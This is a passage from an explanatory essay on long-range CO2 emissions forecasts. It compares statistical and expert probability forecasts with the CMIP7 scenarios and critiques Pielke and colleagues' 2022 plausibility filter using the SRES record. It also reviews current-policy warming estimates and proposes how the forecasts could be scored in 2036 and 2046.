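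The test shows which experts know the limits of their knowledge about the present, but it is weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2100, which depend on events that have not happened yet.

The table compares total CO2 emissions in these forecasts. Two of the ranges come from Welch, who took Liu and Raftery's from a private communication and read Rennert and colleagues' off a chart.

| Forecast | Central estimate (GtCO2) | Range (GtCO2) | Meaning of the range |
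|---|---|---|---|
| Raftery and colleagues | Not stated | 2,300–5,700 | 90% |
| Liu and Raftery | 3,100 | 1,870–5,500 | 95% |
| Welch | 4,200 | 2,900–6,300 | All factors at the 1st or 99th percentile |
| Rennert and colleagues | Not stated | 900–5,700 | 98% |

The forecasts agree fairly well at the top of their ranges and disagree at the bottom, although they start in slightly different years and some cover only fossil fuels and industry. Rennert and colleagues' forecast has by far the lowest minimum, probably because their experts could imagine much stronger climate policy than any in the past record.

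All four ranges extend well above CMIP7's High scenario, in which emissions total 3,820 GtCO2 from 2024 to 2100. Welch's central estimate is also above it. High may be too low. Alternatively, the statistical forecasts may be too high because they rely on decades when solar power was expensive, and cheap solar power has since broken the trend, as the 1973 oil shock did for US energy use. The second explanation seems more likely for Welch's central estimate, but it cannot justify ignoring the top of all four ranges.

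In 2019 Emily Ho and colleagues, including Van Vuuren, showed experts pairs of emissions ranges for 2100, asked which of the two was more likely, and used the answers to calculate a probability distribution for each expert. The experts disagreed widely, but they generally gave the extreme ranges a lower probability.

In 2022 Frances Moore and colleagues published a model in which public opinion, politics, technology and the climate influence one another. They used past observations to rule out some settings and then simulated 100,000 futures. These fell into five groups, whose average warming in 2100 ranged from 1.8°C to 3.6°C. Unlike the scenarios and the statistical forecasts, this model produces climate policy instead of assuming it. But there are few observations of how strongly opinion affects policy, so the results depend heavily on the modellers' choices.

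### The plausibility filter

Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022), in *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C*, filtered 1,164 existing scenarios rather than making a new forecast. They took the scenarios from the databases for the IPCC's 2014 report and the SSPs, and kept those that fitted recent data and a near-term energy outlook.

One test compared each scenario's average growth in fossil and industrial CO2 emissions from 2005 to 2050 with a benchmark. The benchmark used actual emissions up to 2020 and the International Energy Agency's (IEA) projection under stated policies from 2021 to 2050. A scenario passed if its growth rate was within 0.3 percentage points a year of the benchmark, or within 0.1 points in a stricter version. An error of 0.3 points a year adds up to about 14% over the 45 years.

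Only 104 scenarios passed the looser test and 35 passed the stricter one. All the scenarios that passed and had temperature data projected 2–3°C of warming in 2100, with a median of 2.2°C. Every baseline scenario failed the stricter test, and all but one failed the looser one.

The result depends heavily on the IEA's outlook, as Pielke and colleagues acknowledged. When they required scenarios to match only actual emissions from 2005 to 2020, a few with more than 3°C of warming also passed, and the highest 2100 emissions among the passing scenarios rose from just under 40 GtCO2 to 60–80 GtCO2. When they left out 2020, the pandemic year, the highest were 70–100 GtCO2. When they used a different IEA outlook, which assumes that governments keep their announced pledges, scenarios with less than 2°C of warming passed.

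They also noted that the median surviving scenario had almost the same emissions in 2050 as the IEA's "independent projection". This agreement is not confirmation, because the filter had removed every scenario that did not match the projection.

The median of 2.2°C is a poor guide to what is likely, because it depends on which scenarios modellers happened to submit, and many of those were designed to meet climate targets. Half or more of the scenarios that pass the stricter filter assume a world heading for about 2.0–2.4°C, and many remove large amounts of CO2 from the air after 2050. Pielke and colleagues did not assess whether that is feasible. Many scenarios also pass because they overestimate both the growth in income and the fall in energy intensity, and the two errors cancel.

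The filter assumes that scenarios that fit the early data will fit later data better than those that do not. The SRES scenarios provide a test of this, with a decade of early data and 16 years of later data. Actual emissions grew by about 2.8% a year from 2000 to 2010.

| Scenario | Growth 2000–2010, % a year | Projected for 2026 (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| A1B | 3.4 | 49 |
| A1FI | 2.3 | 49 |
| B1 | 2.1 | 39 |
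| A2 | 2.0 | 46 |
| A1T | 1.9 | 42 |
| B2 | 1.5 | 36 |
| Actual | 2.8 | 38 |

The two scenarios that fit best in 2010, A1B and A1FI, are now the furthest from reality. B2 had the worst fit in 2010 and is now one of the two closest.

A longer window might not have helped much. The fast growth lasted from 1999 to 2012, almost as long as the 15 years of data that Pielke and colleagues used. A filter based on the fast-growth years would have favoured RCP8.5. The IEA's energy outlook is supposed to protect against this mistake, but it is also a forecast, and the agency had repeatedly lowered it in the years before the study.

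Pielke and colleagues argued that a scenario that has already diverged from actual emissions cannot happen as written, even if emissions later return to its path. They are right about the path, but someone using a scenario to study the climate of 2090 mostly cares about total emissions. Raftery and colleagues handled the 2000s better because their 90% range allowed for a decade of unusually fast growth.

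The case against the highest scenarios is stronger if it explains why emissions growth has slowed, for example because solar power became cheap, than if it relies on recent growth alone. Data from the early 2000s and from the years after 2005 led Pielke to opposite conclusions about the scenarios, and each conclusion matched the recent record at the time.

### Warming under current policies

Hausfather reviewed five years of studies that estimate warming if governments add no further climate policies. Their central estimates for 2100 had a median of 2.7°C, and most were between 2.3°C and 3.0°C. When the studies included uncertainty about emissions and the climate, the typical range widened to 1.9–3.7°C.

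The agreement between the central estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the studies use similar models, energy data and policy assumptions. The older studies also reflect the policies of 2021.

The estimates are higher than the 2.2°C from the plausibility filter because they assume that policy stays as it is, while most of the scenarios that passed the filter assume that it becomes stricter. Hausfather thought emissions were considerably more likely to fall below the current-policy path than to follow it, since policy has become stronger over the past two decades. Many IPCC authors were less optimistic. In a 2024 survey, 58% of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of 3°C or more by 2100.

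Probability forecasts can also reflect the conditions in which they were made. According to Hausfather, many researchers about 15 years earlier expected 4–5°C of warming without new policies. The evidence cited is a 2009 probability forecast by Andrei Sokolov and colleagues at MIT, published after a decade of fast growth. Raftery and colleagues forecast a median of 3.2°C using data up to 2010, and Liu and Raftery forecast 2.8°C using data up to 2015. The forecasts differ in method and in how they treat policy, but they have moved in the same direction as recent emissions.

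### The designers' objection

Van Vuuren and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the CMIP7 scenarios because doing so requires judgements that are "not widely shared across the community". They thought probabilistic work, such as that of Rennert, Moore, and Liu and Raftery, could provide valuable insights, but left it to later research to assess how likely each scenario is.

The judgements behind probability forecasts affect their results. Five more years of data lowered one median by a fifth, and a different way of weighting experts widened the ranges by almost a third. Welch's treatment of average growth lowered the chance of an income as low as SSP4's from 11% to 1.6%. Forecasters also disagree about whether to include future climate policy.

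Scenarios depend on judgement, as probability forecasts do, and the scenario designers' definition of "plausible" has no numerical threshold. The judgements in a probability forecast are in a form that other people can check and replace.

Three of the scenario designers, Van Vuuren, Riahi and Kriegler, were on the emissions panel of Rennert and colleagues, so they have been willing to give probabilities as individuals. This is consistent with their position, because an expert can state a personal view that a committee would not endorse. It suggests an easy compromise, which is for the designers to publish the spread of their individual probabilities next to the scenarios without agreeing on a single figure.

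### Scoring the forecasts in 2036 and 2046

A forecast can be scored only if its exact contents are still available. The archive for *The Social Cost of Carbon* contains 10,000 simulated futures, so in 2036 anyone can calculate the share that have lower emissions than the real world. A share of 50% would mean the forecast was well centred, while 1% would mean emissions were much lower than the forecasters thought likely. Raftery and colleagues also published their data and code.

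In Welch's forecast, emissions per person start at 5.35 tonnes in 2021 and grow by 0.2% a year on average, with yearly shocks of 2.3%. This gives a 90% range of 5.0–5.9 tonnes for 2026. Actual emissions are about 43 GtCO2 for 8.3 billion people, or 5.2 tonnes each, which is inside the range and slightly below its centre. By 2036 the range is 4.8–6.4 tonnes, or about 43–57 GtCO2 if the world has 8.9 billion people. If total emissions are still 43 GtCO2 then, they will be at the bottom of the range, and any fall will put them below it.

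Welch could fairly reply that the forecast assumes no new climate policy, so a fall caused by policy does not count against it. Baseline scenarios are hard to test for the same reason. That defence is weaker for Raftery and colleagues, who extended trends that already include some policy, and for Rennert and colleagues, whose experts were asked to consider future policy.

One world total for 2036 and another for 2046 would still be very little evidence, but country forecasts provide more. If the 90% ranges from Raftery and colleagues are well calibrated, about 15 of their 152 countries should fall outside them in any given year. But a global recession or a boom in China affects many countries at once, so 30 misses in one year could be chance. Thirty misses in each of several separate years, mostly in the same direction, would show that the ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place.

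Scorers should also check population, income and CO2 per dollar separately. They should apply the same test to a simple rule, such as extending the previous 20 years' growth with a range based on past errors.

The plausibility filter cannot be scored this way, because Pielke and colleagues gave the surviving scenarios no probabilities. For now, researchers can only check whether emissions stay within the filter's range. By 2046 they will also be able to repeat the SRES test on the 1,164 scenarios and see whether those that passed the filter in 2022 did better than those that failed.
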